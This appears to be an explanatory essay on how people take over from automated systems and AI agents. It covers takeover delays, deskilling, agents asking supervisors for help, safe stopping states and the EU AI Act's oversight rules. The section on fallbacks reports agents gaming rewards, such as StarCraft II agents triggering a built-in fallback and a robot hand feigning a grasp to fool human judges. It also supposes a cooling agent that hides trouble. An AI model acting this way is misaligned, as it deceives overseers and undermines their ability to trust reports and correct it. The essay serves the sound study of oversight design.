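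Some drivers take much longer when the handover isn't urgent. In the simulator study *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 20 m/s, a car covers 54 metres in 2.72 seconds and 514 metres in 25.7 seconds. Engineers who design for the average driver would therefore leave slower drivers too little road.

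Drivers may also need time to drive well again after taking the wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. These drivers were taking over a familiar task, but an operator who takes over from an agent in the middle of an unfamiliar plan must first work out what the agent was doing, which could take much longer.

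### Does automation erode the skill to take over?

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes the human job harder in the situations where it matters most. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose their skill, and they lack the up-to-date picture of the process that they used to build up by controlling it. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably happening, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people seldom have to intervene.

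In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and they stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The accident shows how suddenly a system can return control in conditions that people rarely practise, though one accident can't establish how much automation had weakened the pilots' skill.

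A more recent study supports Bainbridge's point about skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to detect growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

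Evidence from airline pilots is more mixed. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, if sometimes rusty. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Bainbridge's prediction therefore seems to hold better for following a situation than for handling the controls. This is discouraging for people who supervise agents, because their job is mainly to follow the situation.

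When an agent searches widely, regular practice may not be enough to prepare operators to take over. A tank operator who heats a batch by hand every week could stay skilled at the gentle-steam method but have no experience of a tank with a very hot jacket. Operators need to practise recovering from the states the agent reaches, and the training has to change when the agent finds a new kind of plan.

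### Agents that call for help

An agent that asks for help before it acts avoids most of the timing problem, because the person can think while the agent waits. The robot planner in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* uses a fixed rule for this and calls a person after three failed inspections.

The rule works only if the inspector recognises bad plans. In tests on 390 examples from new scenes, three versions of the inspector correctly passed or failed 90.0% to 97.7% of plans. But allowing three attempts gives unsafe plans three chances to pass. If the inspector wrongly passes 2.3% of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of three unsafe plans 6.7% of the time. If it wrongly passes 10%, this rises to 27%. The reported accuracy counts both unsafe plans that passed and good plans that failed, so the real rate of passing unsafe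 plans may be higher or lower than these figures. When an unsafe plan passes, the robot carries it out without calling anyone. The planner also often needed help. Across five groups of ten scenes, human reviewers confirmed that between 20% and 50% of scenes ended with a safe plan that completed the task.

In *The Oversight Game*, Stanford researchers Overman and Bayati (2025) trained agents to decide when to ask a supervisor. At each step, the agent chooses between acting and asking, while the supervisor chooses between trusting and overseeing. The supervisor can correct or stop the agent only if the agent asks and the supervisor has chosen to oversee. Both receive the same score. In one experiment, an unsafe action lowered that score by 50 points, a question by 0.1 and oversight by another 0.1. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, asking and overseeing are worthwhile when the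 probability of such an action is above 0.2 / 50, or 0.4%.

In that experiment, an agent learned to cross a simple grid before the researchers placed lava on its usual route. The supervisor didn't know the way to the goal and could only choose random moves that avoided the lava. The share of unsafe actions still fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent reached its goal. A supervisor who is worse than the agent at a task can therefore make the agent safer, provided the supervisor can recognise the danger.

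Overman and Bayati then trained language models on everyday tasks with missing information, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. After training, the agent asked its supervisor at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. However, a second language model played the human supervisor. If the agent's mistakes were independent, it would also have a 45% chance of failing to ask at least once in 100 risky steps.

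The training scores depended on the researchers' description of which steps were risky. An agent that puts the risk of full steam at 0.1%, because its model leaves out the hot wall, would have no reason to ask the supervisor. Overman and Bayati also gave the supervisor no way to override an agent that doesn't ask, so that they could study what makes an agent defer voluntarily. A plant would need a separate monitor for times when the agent doesn't ask.

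An agent can also ask too often, which makes its questions less informative. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the agent and the person each know something the other doesn't. The person can infer from a question that the agent has noticed something, but only if the agent asks selectively. If it asks at every step, the person learns nothing from the question and has to judge each case from what they already knew.

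### When the fallback becomes part of the plan

An agent may also learn to hand over control because doing so earns reward. Dharna and colleagues describe early experiments in which researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents' rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. The simulator then returned the units to the game's built-in program, which played quite well, and the agents received the reward for its victories.

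The researchers changed the boundary rules so that the built-in program could no longer step in. Nobody had designed that program as a safety fallback, but a real fallback could create the same incentive. Suppose a cooling agent expects to score 60 on a hot afternoon, while the site's conventional rules would score 70. If the agent gets credit for whatever happens after a handover, it gains by triggering one. The monitor would then log a series of successful rescues, and the operators might not realise that the agent had triggered the handovers.

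A penalty for handovers creates the opposite incentive. If a handover deducts 15 points, the agent expects 55 points from handing over to the fallback and 60 from continuing, so it stays in control even when it should call for help. It might also learn to hide trouble. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to hold the object. A person deciding when to take over from an agent relies on similar images and reports.

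In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved that, under certain conditions, some common learning methods give an agent no reason to seek or prevent interruptions, and that others need only small changes to do the same. Engineers can also exclude periods when the fallback was in control from the agent's training data, and check whether handovers become more frequent as training continues.

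### Tasks with no safe stopping point

Many fallbacks stop the machine, which isn't always safe. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight can't, and closing a steam valve doesn't stop a chemical reaction that produces its own heat, as at T2 Laboratories. In office work, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some customers in both databases and others in neither.

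For such tasks, the fallback has to lead to a state that the system can maintain for a while, and the plan must keep that state within reach. Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 60 minutes and is 40 minutes from the nearest airport. If it flies directly away from the airport for t minutes, it can return only if

60 − t ≥ 40 + t,

so it must turn back within 10 minutes. A monitor can apply this rule without knowing why the agent wanted to fly further.

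Turning back early also gives people time to take over. If the aircraft turns back immediately, it reaches the airport with 20 minutes of fuel left, and the crew have the whole flight back to work out what went wrong. Software can handle the first few seconds of an emergency, when people are too slow to respond, and bring the system to a state where a person has minutes to decide. For the customer records, the agent could move one small group at a time and keep the old copy until somebody has checked the new one.

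### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

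Article 14 does not set a maximum takeover time or require regular practice in manual control. Its wording also assumes that the system has a safe state it can halt in. A provider whose system has no such state will have to design one, and its engineers will have to work out how quickly a person can realistically respond.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which remain under separate EU safety rules.
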